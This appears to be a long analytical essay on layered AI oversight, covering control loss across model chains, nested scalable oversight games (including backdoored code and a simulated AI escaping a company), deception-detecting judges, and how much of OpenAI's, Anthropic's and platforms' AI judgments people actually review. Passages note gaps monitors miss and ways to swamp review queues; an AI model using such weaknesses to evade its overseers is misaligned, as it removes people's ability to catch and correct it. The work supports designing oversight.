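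Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs of twelve invented facts through six AI models in a row, each of which saw only the previous message and had to rewrite the whole brief. A strong model still had at least 97.3 per cent of the facts after six handoffs in all five formats. Most of the small loss came when the first model put the brief into its format, and the messages hardly changed after that, so assuming that a constant fraction α of the facts survives each handoff would have overstated the loss. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61 and 82 per cent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.92 to 0.97.

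In a further test with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there at the sixth handoff in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the format. The reply to Marris and Mueller would predict this, since no model in the chain could know the right name.

These models only had to copy. Zeng cites a study of delegation in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages, and attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content. An evaluator transforms the content by turning a case into a verdict and a few sentences of reasons, so Zeng's strong-model figures are probably a best case. The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy. An earlier study had 15 AI agents play the game of telephone and told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When *The PIMMUR Principles*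 (2025) repeated the game without that instruction, the message drifted significantly faster.

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three models judge whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should lose office in a recall vote. All three models had the same official background, but only the first also saw ten slanted comments from social media. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments shifted the first model's verdict by 0.171. The second model received that verdict with its reasons, and its own verdict shifted by 0.105. The third model's verdict shifted by 0.078, so more than half of the original shift had disappeared after two handoffs.

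Models only partly corrected the verdicts they inherited. When an inherited verdict differed from what a model would have concluded from the evidence alone, the model changed it 42 per cent of the time and, on average, moved it about a quarter of the way toward its own conclusion. Correction was weaker when the sender and receiver were built on the same model. Those receivers repeated the sender's verdict 76 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for receivers built on a different model. The test covered one political question and two handoffs, and because recall has no agreed right answer, it measured influence and not accuracy. A sound verdict from a well-informed first model would presumably also lose influence as it moved up the hierarchy.

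Hsu and colleagues also varied what each model passed on, and found that most of the influence travelled in the written reasons. When a model forwarded only its verdict and its confidence, the later models' drift fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Sending only scores upwards might therefore reduce drift, but a reviewer needs the reasons to check the verdict. The reasons gave little warning of the influence in this experiment, since only 4.9 per cent of those the exposed model wrote repeated a claim from the comments. It seems safer to send the reasons along with the original work, but without any untrusted material, and to use a different model in the next layer. Untrusted material should be left out because showing the comments to all three models preserved more of the distortion than showing them only to the first.

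In human organisations, too, some kinds of control weaken more than others between levels. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and found that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. If AI layers are similar, a criterion such as "the refund matches the policy" will survive more layers than "the reply was considerate".

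Losses might also compound. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss who decides what to ask based on what she already knows. Slightly wrong information leads her to ask slightly wrong questions, which bring back worse information. In eight of ten runs over 100 decisions, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently, and the other two collapsed when run for longer. The collapse depends on the assumption that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, which the simulation includes by raising the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. In an earlier version, where the quality of the answers was simply proportional to the quality of the questions, control varied but never collapsed. The loop is still worth worrying about, because reviewers who see only what the evaluators send them will rewrite the criteria to deal with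 those cases.

Economists have had trouble explaining α, which Williamson assumed. According to Mookherjee's survey, the best-known attempt, by Calvo and Wellisz in 1978, found no limit on a firm's size as long as workers cannot tell when someone is checking them. In a 1994 model by Qian, every supervisor's effort multiplies the firm's output. Mookherjee finds a limit on size in one version of this model, but he complains that it assumes without explanation that a supervisor's effort matters beyond its effect on the people below. Goubko and Mishin cite the same model as evidence that control loss cannot limit growth. A designer of evaluators doesn't need to settle this argument, because they can measure the evaluators' α by comparing a few hundred original cases with what reached the top.

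### Wages and delay

Layers add expense and delay as well as reducing fidelity. Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* takes both wages and time into account and finds that spans should widen towards the bottom. The difference between levels shrinks as saving time becomes more important and saving wages less, and it disappears when wages do not count at all. Keren and Levhari thought this agreed with studies of real organisations, in which businesses tend to have wider spans lower down and armies, where cost matters less, keep them more uniform.

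An AI hierarchy is unusual in that its lower layers are cheap and quick while its top layer is expensive and slow. Wages hardly matter among the AI layers, so Keren and Levhari's result would imply roughly equal fan-outs there. Another AI layer might add seconds or minutes to a verdict, while a case that reaches a person waits in a queue and then takes ten minutes. Since an extra AI layer adds little expense or delay, the main argument against one is control loss.

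### More layers leave coverage where it was

The number of AI layers does not affect the share of cases that people review. The ten reviewers look at 300 cases out of a million whether there is one AI layer or six.

The layers change which 300 cases reach a reviewer and in what form. A reviewer might see a whole case because an evaluator flagged it, a case with two conflicting verdicts attached, or only a summary of many cases.

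A company that reports its coverage should count only the cases that a person opened, not every case included in a summary. Together, 300 summaries of 3,333 judgments each account for the whole million. But someone who spends ten minutes on a summary, reading 238 words a minute, gets through 2,380 words, or about 0.7 of a word for each judgment, so nobody has looked at those judgments in any useful sense. Williamson made the same point about executives, who can take in news of a new division only by giving up some of the detail they used to get about the old ones.

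### Why designers still keep middle layers

A middle layer can save a lot of money. Suppose a careful evaluator costs 10 cents a judgment and a crude one costs half a cent. At a million judgments a day, using only the careful one costs $100,000. If the crude one reads everything and passes on the most suspicious 5 per cent, the daily total is $10,000, split equally between the two. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) describes a screen of this kind, in which a lie detector routes suspicious responses while people or models label training data.

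When a crude evaluator screens outputs for a careful one, it limits how many bad outputs the pair can catch. If the screen catches 90 per cent of them and the careful evaluator recognises 95 per cent of those, the pair catches 85.5 per cent, and improving the careful evaluator can never raise that figure above 90 per cent. It therefore makes sense to tune the crude evaluator to flag too much, and the money it saves covers the cost of checking the false alarms.

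Middle layers also supply second opinions. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) analyzes how these affect which projects get approved. If each judge accepts a given kind of project with probability p, a project that needs two approvals gets through with probability p², and one that either judge can approve alone gets through with probability p(2 − p). Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones, so the better rule depends on how common and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

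In the running example, suppose 1,000 of the million outputs are bad, and an evaluator objects to 90 per cent of the bad ones and one in a thousand of the good ones. One evaluator alone flags 1,899 cases, 900 of them bad. If two evaluators read everything and either can flag a case, people get 2,987 cases, 990 of them bad. If both have to object, people get 811 cases, 810 of them bad. For a team that can read only 300, requiring both objections is much more attractive, although it misses 190 bad outputs, compared with 100 for a single evaluator.

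These figures assume that the two evaluators make their mistakes independently, which two copies of one model would not.

A summarising layer can detect patterns that no single case reveals. Suppose a fault affects 300 judgments a day, none of which looks odd enough to flag. Reviewers who read 300 randomly chosen cases a day would find one about every 11 days. A model that reads all the verdicts together might spot the cluster the same evening. The model might also leave the cluster out of its summary, so it makes sense to have it list the cases behind each claim for reviewers to open.

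### When the overseer is weaker than the system it judges

Screens, second opinions and summaries all deal with volume. A hierarchy may also need layers because the model doing the work is more capable than the evaluator judging it. Adding more copies of the evaluator doesn't help then, because if one copy can't follow a proof, a thousand copies can't either. A company can find out which problem it has by giving the evaluator a single case and plenty of time. If the verdict improves, the evaluator was overloaded. If it stays wrong, the evaluator is too weak or has poor instructions.

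*FormalJudge* (2026) found that smaller judges were noticeably worse than larger ones at detecting deception by AI agents. It used four sizes of one model family as both judges and agents, and tested all 16 pairings. Each judge had to tell 200 deceptive records of an agent's work from 200 honest ones. Accuracy dropped substantially as the agents grew larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent invented reasoning.

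The usual proposal is to work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one until that model can be trusted too. Engels and three co-authors call this nested scalable oversight and tried to calculate how many stages it should have.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a contest between two AI models, played out in four games. The "Houdini" tries to get away with something and the "Guard" tries to stop it. In Mafia, five villagers use discussion and votes to work out which other player is secretly killing them off. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds before a judge who cannot see the source text. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result on one input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, a simulated AI spends five imaginary months trying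 to escape from a company while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates events and rules on the outcome.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game based on these results, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and co-authors plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected the game ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise steadily, and flatten again once there is nothing left to improve. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

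The effect of general ability on each role differed a good deal between the games. In Mafia both roles improved, and the Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames the Guards improved while the Houdinis stayed about level, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis improved steeply while the Guards stayed nearly level. The more capable models produced more working backdoors there but did not hide them any better.

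### Finding the best number of steps

Suppose the model to be overseen is G points of general ability above the trusted Guard. With n steps, the Guard oversees a model only G/n points stronger, which then becomes the Guard for a model another G/n points stronger, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Engels et al. computed this chance for every n from 1 to 20 and took the highest.

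In the simplest case, skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability. Let A be the number of points by which a Guard is rated above a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance of success is then (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))^(−n). The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Guard has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
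| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Each extra step makes every contest easier but adds one more that the Guard has to win. Where the game favours the Guard, the first few steps help a lot and later ones do slight harm. Where it doesn't, using several steps is worse than making one hopeless attempt. The same paper proves that when the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of G. When the game strongly favours the Houdini, the best number is one.

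Layers added for capability pose a different design problem from layers added for volume. Each volume layer multiplies the work that people's attention has to cover, so the designer wants as few as possible. For capability, the best number may be three or four, but the designer should first find out whether the task favours the overseer at all. If it does not, the designer should change the task, perhaps by making the stronger model show its working in a form that is easier to check.

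Engels and co-authors estimated the chance of success in each of their games at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge would get 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The chances fall further as the gap widens. The best number of steps rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps.

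I would not plan a real system around these percentages. The 14 models in the study ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend straight lines past the data. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind the models companies use now. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and multiplying the success rates assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. A Guard that misses something subtle may well pass on a flawed model as trusted, and later steps would then be less likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

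The formula also shows how the risk of failure grows with repetition, which matters more for a company that keeps replacing its models. If each new generation needs its own chain and each chain has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 per cent at the seventh generation.

### Later evidence on climbing in stages

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tests the same idea in training. A small model labelled chess puzzles to train a larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to a model with 14 billion parameters. At each stage, a small network used the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels were right, and kept only those.

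| How the 14-billion-parameter model was trained | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly by the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly by the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Directly by the 8-billion-parameter model, with filter | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, with filter | 48.2% |

The intermediate stages added one percentage point without the filter and, with it, about four over training by the smallest model. With the filter, the chain also beat training on the same number of correct answers from the puzzle database, which gave 40.0 per cent, partly because the database's "correct" move was not always the best one. The filter needs some labelled examples to learn from, and it worked much less well on a different type of task from the one it had learned on. Still, the comparison suggests that stages help when each one discards its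 doubtful verdicts before the next builds on them. A company that stacks evaluators of increasing strength could do the same by passing up only the verdicts it has reason to trust and sending the rest to people.

However, a stronger evaluator is not always the answer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where a 20-line program could detect every violation. The models averaged 60.9 per cent, and the best scored 70. Models with greater general ability did not do detectably better, although a test of only nine models would have missed a moderate effect. Once the instructions told the models what to compare, their scores were 99.7 and 100 per cent. For a company whose evaluators miss things, rewriting the criteria or handing the checkable part to an ordinary program costs much less than another layer and adds no control loss. *FormalJudge* also supports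 this, since its formal checks outperformed the AI judges by a wider margin as the agents became more capable.

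## What share of judgments people see in systems now running

In the coverage calculation, ten reviewers see 0.03 per cent of a million daily judgments. Operators of real systems rarely state this share, but some publish enough data to calculate it, or at least to show which number is missing.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to review the records of its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning actions that go against what the people in charge intended. In March 2026 the company published totals for the first five months of monitoring. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

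If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people reviewed no more than about one run in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, a sixth of the coverage in the running example. The alert threshold decided how much people saw, and shortage of time doesn't seem to be the reason they saw so little. A thousand alerts over five months is fewer than seven a day, and at half an hour each, one person could deal with a day's alerts in an afternoon. At the same escalation rate, evaluators in the running example would escalate 50 of the million judgments, and the ten reviewers would have room for 250 more.

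The figure of 1,000 is only a rough guide to human attention. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system, so people looked at fewer real problems than the total suggests. But the employee who sets an agent to work usually sees some of what it produces, and employees reported some incidents themselves, all of which the monitor had flagged. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would miss any misbehaviour that neither an employee nor the monitor detected. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

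Some runs were also never eligible for monitoring. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report for the research nonprofit METR on the system as it stood up to 21 July, Rein and Kaufman (2026) estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible, as was 99.2 per cent of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents. These figures are as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

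### Four AI layers and a random 5 per cent

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a system with four AI layers below the people. The lowest, layer 0 in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works. The model produces that activity anyway, so a probe adds very little computation to a run. Above the probes come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. Presumably each layer spends more effort on a case than the one below it and receives fewer cases, as when a crude evaluator screens cases for a careful one.

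OpenAI also escalates a large random sample, 5 per cent, of the runs that nothing flagged, because you can't tell from a screen's flags what it misses. If the probes flag a share f of all runs and the sample goes from them to the model reviewer, the reviewer receives f + 0.05(1 − f) of all runs.

| Share of runs the probes flag | Share reaching the model reviewer | Part of the reviewer's load that is random |
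|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |

The model reviewer reads at least one run in 20 because of the random sample. Unless the probes flag nearly 5 per cent of runs, that sample is most of what it reads, so better probes would save little computing at the next layer.

People can review only a small part of the 5 per cent sample. In the running example, the sample would be about 50,000 cases a day, and one day's cases would take ten people 167 days to review, so nearly all of them have to stop at the AI layers. If those layers passed on one sampled case in a thousand, people would get 50 a day, and they would see a run the probes hadn't flagged only after a stronger model had found something wrong with it. This tests the probes against the stronger models, but testing those models against human judgment requires sending some of the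 sample straight to people, regardless of the models' results. OpenAI separately lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates the system.

The October design probably checks each doubtful run much more closely before anyone has to read it than the system behind the March figures did. The added layers do not by themselves raise the share of runs that people see.

### Anthropic's merged changes

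OpenAI's monitor checks work that nobody expected people to read in full. By contrast, many software companies have long required a second engineer to approve each code change before it is merged into the shared code, and AI is now making this full human review less common.

Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Its daily chart shows that the growth was abrupt, and *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the chart in detail. The table adds the number of full-time reviewers needed to read every change if each does 30 reviews a day, as in the running example.

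| Time in 2026 | Changes merged a day | Reviewers needed to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| January, weekdays | about 1,000 | 33 |
| May, average | about 2,500 | 83 |
| Mid-August | over 10,000 | 333 |
| Early September | about 17,000 | 567 |
| 9 September, the peak | 30,401 | 1,013 |

The chart suggests that 30,000 was closer to a peak day than to the September average. Even so, the 83 reviewers who could have read every change in May could have read only about 8 per cent of the changes on the peak day. Coverage can fall that far in four months without anyone deciding to review less. Willison guesses that new, stronger models were a key factor in the increase. If so, the next release could bring another jump.

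Anthropic's Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding agent, published an account in October of how it reviews code. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team says it aims to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reverts, which are merged changes that the team has to undo.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, counts seven layers in the process and sets out how they work. Claude first runs the tests and the build, and another copy, starting with a fresh context, reads the change. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and only the ones that survive the vote get posted. A separate security review can block the merge, and so can a failed automated test. A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve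 it, starting from zero. Documentation changes need no human approval and high-risk changes need two, according to claudenews (2026), in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*.

This funnel sends people code changes of a risky kind, even if every AI reviewer has passed them, whereas OpenAI's sends people an agent's run when a monitor finds something suspicious in it. If the AI reviewers share a blind spot, people still see the risky changes that all of them got wrong. But people see none of the changes that the classifier wrongly put in the lowest tier.

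The share of changes that people see here depends on how many fall into each tier, but the headline figures cover merges and reverts instead. Suppose the classifier put 80 per cent of changes in the tier that needs no human approval, 15 per cent in the tier that needs one and 5 per cent in the tier that needs two. People would then see 20 per cent of changes, with an average of 0.25 approvals per change. If the whole company worked that way, the peak day would have required about 7,600 approvals, enough work for 253 full-time reviewers. If 98 per cent of changes needed no approval and the rest needed one, 20 reviewers would be enough.

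The team intends to go further, with a goal of at most one person in the loop for each pull request (a proposed change), according to Human Coders News' *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (2026). It is unclear who that person would be. If it is the engineer who asked for the change, no second person reads it, and two approvals for risky changes would be a temporary exception.

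The evidence that this works is that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. But if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team would still have reverted 20 per cent more changes in total. claudenews adds that the team may have become better at giving agents low-risk work, and that releasing features behind switches may have kept failures from becoming incidents. Reverts also count only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they are a better check on crashes than on code that is subtly wrong or hard to maintain.

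Every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. paddo's logs give some idea of what a different model might add. A second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them (57 per cent). One developer's logs are not a random sample, and developers probably ask for a second opinion more often on difficult changes. But even if the true rate were much lower, a different model would still catch enough of the serious bugs Claude missed to matter.

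### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence of how the share of work people review changes as output grows comes from a more ordinary firm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

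Output barely moved when the target was announced. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more, nearly doubling by the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and used developers whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but reviewers did receive more pull requests, whatever the cause.

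Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The extra ones were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so the amount of reading probably more than doubled. Within months of the target, automated reviewers covered a larger share of pull requests than people did. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat, which may mean the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the human reviews had been catching less than people assumed.

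By headcount, the company had enough engineers to avoid this retreat. It averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, or roughly 330 per working day, among several hundred engineers. Even at three times that rate, each engineer would have had two or three to review a day. But reviewing takes time from engineers' own work, and it isn't spread evenly. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-assisted output concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. A company can therefore run short of review capacity while it still has plenty of engineers, so headcount is a poor estimate of the number of reviewers in the coverage calculation.

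Automated accounts made about 38 per cent of the review entries in their data and about half of all comments. A company that calculated coverage by counting every pull request its records marked as "reviewed" would have seen healthy levels of review while people were doing less of it. To establish when a person first looked at a change, He and colleagues had to identify the bots by their names and behaviour and settle borderline cases by hand.

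### Content moderation under the Digital Services Act

Social media platforms have run this kind of hierarchy for longer than software companies have. Software judges posts as users upload them, and moderators handle a small part of the total. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, large platforms in the European Union must by law publish figures about their moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report how many moderation measures they took, how they used automation and how accurate it was, how many users complained, and how many decisions they reversed. The largest must also report the number of moderators for each official EU language.

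This funnel is unusual because users choose many of the cases that get a second look, by complaining. The Act bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, so qualified staff have to supervise the outcome. Suppose a platform's software removed a million posts in a day, users contested 2 per cent of the removals, and a person spent one minute on each complaint. The 20,000 complaints would take 333 hours, or the whole working day of 67 moderators. If 30 per cent of the complaints succeeded, the platform would know of 6,000 wrong removals, or 0.6 per cent of all removals. The real number would be higher, since some users whose posts were wrongly removed never complain.

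Someone who reported a post can also contest a decision to leave it up. A harmful post that nobody reports never reaches this stage.

Platforms have to count the measures they took, but not the posts that software checked and left alone, which are nearly all the posts it checks. Outsiders can therefore estimate how often people take part in removals, but not what share of all the software's judgments people see. Knowing the number of moderators isn't enough to work out that share either, without knowing how many cases each one handles and how long they spend on each.

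### Comparing the funnels

| System | What goes in | What sends a case to a person | Share people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor, five months to March 2026 | Tens of millions of agent runs | An alert of at least moderate severity | At most about 0.005% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | All of the team's proposed changes | A classifier's view of the risk | Depends on the share of changes in each tier |
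| The company He and colleagues studied | 196,212 pull requests over 28 months | A colleague's review | Less than automated reviewers cover |
| A large platform under the Digital Services Act | Everything users post | Often a complaint | Unknown without the number of posts left alone |

The percentages show how much each system depends on its AI layers being right. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly passes a run, there is almost no chance that a separate reviewer will come across it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, a colleague might still have read a wrongly passed change. OpenAI's low percentage does not show that its oversight is worse than the others', because an alert there brings a person a case that a model has already found suspicious, while an approval in a code review may take a few seconds.

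The sources also differ in which numbers are missing. OpenAI reported the volume and the number of alerts but could not say how much the monitor missed. The Claude Code team described its process but not the share of changes in each tier, which is needed to calculate coverage. Platforms publish reversals, which partly measure error, but are not required to publish the volume.

Review time is the hardest figure to find for any of these systems. Pull-request histories record when someone approved a change but not how long they spent reading it, so an eight-second approval and a forty-minute one both count as a review. He and colleagues could measure the time from the first human review to the merge, but that includes the hours when nobody was reviewing.

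## Choosing which judgments go to a person

The ten reviewers in the running example can review 300 of the million judgments made each day. Suppose 100 of the million are seriously wrong, such as refusals of valid insurance claims. If the company picks the 300 at random, each wrong judgment has a 0.03 per cent chance of selection, so the chance of picking at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^100, or about 3 per cent. The reviewers would see a serious error about once a month, and about 3,300 others would go unreviewed in that time.

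The evaluators can do much better, because they have read every case. Suppose they also score each judgment for how likely it is to be wrong. The company sends people the 250 judgments with the highest scores, plus 50 picked at random from the rest. If the ranking puts 90 of the 100 wrong judgments among those 250, people see 90 serious errors a day.

That takes a very good ranking, since only about one sound judgment in 6,250 can score high enough to reach the list. An evaluator that flags 90 per cent of wrong judgments and one sound judgment in a thousand would flag about 1,090 cases. If nothing sorts them further, 250 reviews would find about 21 errors. Flagging every wrong judgment would raise this only to 23, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 38.

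Even the good ranking leaves ten errors among the 999,750 cases below the cut. Each day's 50 random reviews have a 0.05 per cent chance of including one of them, so they find one every five and a half years on average. Meanwhile the reviewers are busy with 90 real errors a day and have good reason to think the system works. If a new kind of mistake made the evaluators miss 200 errors a day, the random reviews would still take about 100 days to find the first.

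### Ranking by the evaluator's doubts

The easiest way to rank cases for human review is by the evaluator's uncertainty, which it can return with its verdict. This works to the extent that the evaluator is more uncertain when it is wrong. Unlike the workers in Garicano's model, an evaluator can be wrong with high confidence, and those errors end up at the bottom of the list.

Models also differ in how much doubt it takes before they hand over a decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured these implicit thresholds and found a gap of 25 percentage points between two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, and of 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Model size did not predict how far the threshold moved or in which direction. A company that lets its evaluators decide when to escalate could therefore find its queue several times longer, or nearly empty, after a routine upgrade. The same study got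 close to the best possible decisions by letting models reason and telling them what errors and reviews cost. Taking the 250 highest scores every day keeps the queue at a constant length, although an upgrade can still change which cases are in it.

There may also be far too many doubtful cases for people to review. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined AI judgments that combine scores on several criteria. In 2,222 of 26,710 judgments, or 8.3 per cent, the scores alone did not settle the verdict, which depended on the weight given to each criterion. At that rate a million judgments would include 83,000 such cases, and ten reviewers could read one in 277. Reviewers would again have to choose at random, because sending undecided cases to people provides no way to choose among the 83,000. The people who write the criteria could probably do more by stating which criterion takes priority.

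### Ranking by what a review is worth

A wrong verdict on a $5 refund matters less than one on a drug dose. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) builds this into a rule for content moderation. It estimates the chance that a model's decision is correct and escalates the decision if that chance falls below a cutoff. It sets the cutoff to minimise the combined cost of reviews and undetected mistakes. If the estimate is accurate and reviewers catch every mistake, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For example, if a review costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, any decision more than 1 per cent likely to be wrong should be escalated.

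The rule doesn't depend on how many reviewers the company has. If 20,000 of the million judgments pass the 1 per cent mark, the company needs 667 reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model scored 125 deliberately difficult actions by AI agents, and the penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that someone should have blocked and one point for a needless escalation. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

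The company can review only 300 cases, so it has to raise the cutoff until 300 qualify. That cutoff helps the company decide how many reviewers to hire. If the 300th case has a 20 per cent chance of being a $1,000 error, reviewing it is worth $200, and the cases just below the cutoff are worth almost as much to review. Since a review costs $10, the company needs more reviewers.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a review can still change anything and how much time the review takes. One way to combine these is to multiply the chance of error, the harm and the chance that a reviewer can correct the error, then divide by the minutes the review takes.

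| Case | Chance of error | Harm | Chance a review fixes it | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-sounding reply to a customer | 60% | $20 | 90% | 5 | $2.16 |
| Payment already sent abroad | 40% | $4,000 | 5% | 15 | $5.33 |
| Large refund not yet paid | 5% | $4,000 | 90% | 15 | $12.00 |

Ranking by review value can put the most suspicious case last. In the paper's test, on a benchmark made from public data, its benefit was modest. When reviewers could check 20 per cent of answers, it nearly tied with ranking by risk on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another, but that advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

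One clear advantage of ranking judgments by severity instead of suspicion is that a large refund can reach a person even when every evaluator is sure about it. But somebody has to decide what counts as severe. Turan had a model play three reviewers with different temperaments and rate the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more than that, but a company should still decide what counts as severe before it ranks judgments.

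### Sharing out a fixed number of reviews

Reviewers are good at different things, so it matters who gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to a team whose members each have a limited workload. One model learns from past cases how likely each expert is to be right on a given kind of case, and needs only one expert's verdict per past case. Another model estimates how likely the automatic decision is to be right. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

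Assigning the batch together matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Anna is right on 95 per cent of billing cases and 90 per cent of medical ones, while Ben is right on 90 and 60 per cent. Each has time for one more case, and one of each kind is waiting. If the billing case arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, Anna takes it and Ben gets the medical case, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Anna the medical case and Ben the billing case raises this to 1.80.

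DeCCaF learns from past data and treats each expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead learns who is good at what while the work is going on, and keeps each agent within a long-run limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for consulting an expert depend on how busy the experts already are. In the running example, an incident that tripled the flagged cases to 900 would leave the team 600 cases, or two days' work, behind by evening. By then, a refund that someone could have stopped at noon would have been paid. The cutoff should therefore rise as the queue grows, and reviewers should take the most valuable case next, even if others have waited longer.

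*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as changing with the work they have already done. Its method, FALCON, uses both the new case and the workload so far to decide whether a person should handle it, and keeps the human share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. Turan simulated a simpler version for AI agents, with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 cases and then becomes less reliable with each one. Escalating 72 per cent of the 125 actions let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, while escalating all of them let through 39 per cent. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Still, the simulation gives a reason not to treat the 300 reviews as a quota to fill with weak cases on a quiet day.

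An attacker can exploit limited capacity too. In another of Turan's simulations, someone hides one malicious action among harmless ones that also go to the reviewer. When the system escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones got the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. In the running example, a customer who submitted a few hundred strange requests could fill most of the 250 places and push out other people's cases. Limiting how many places one account can take would help. The 50 random reviews are hardly affected, because a few hundred extra cases barely change a draw from a million.

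### The MASAI trial

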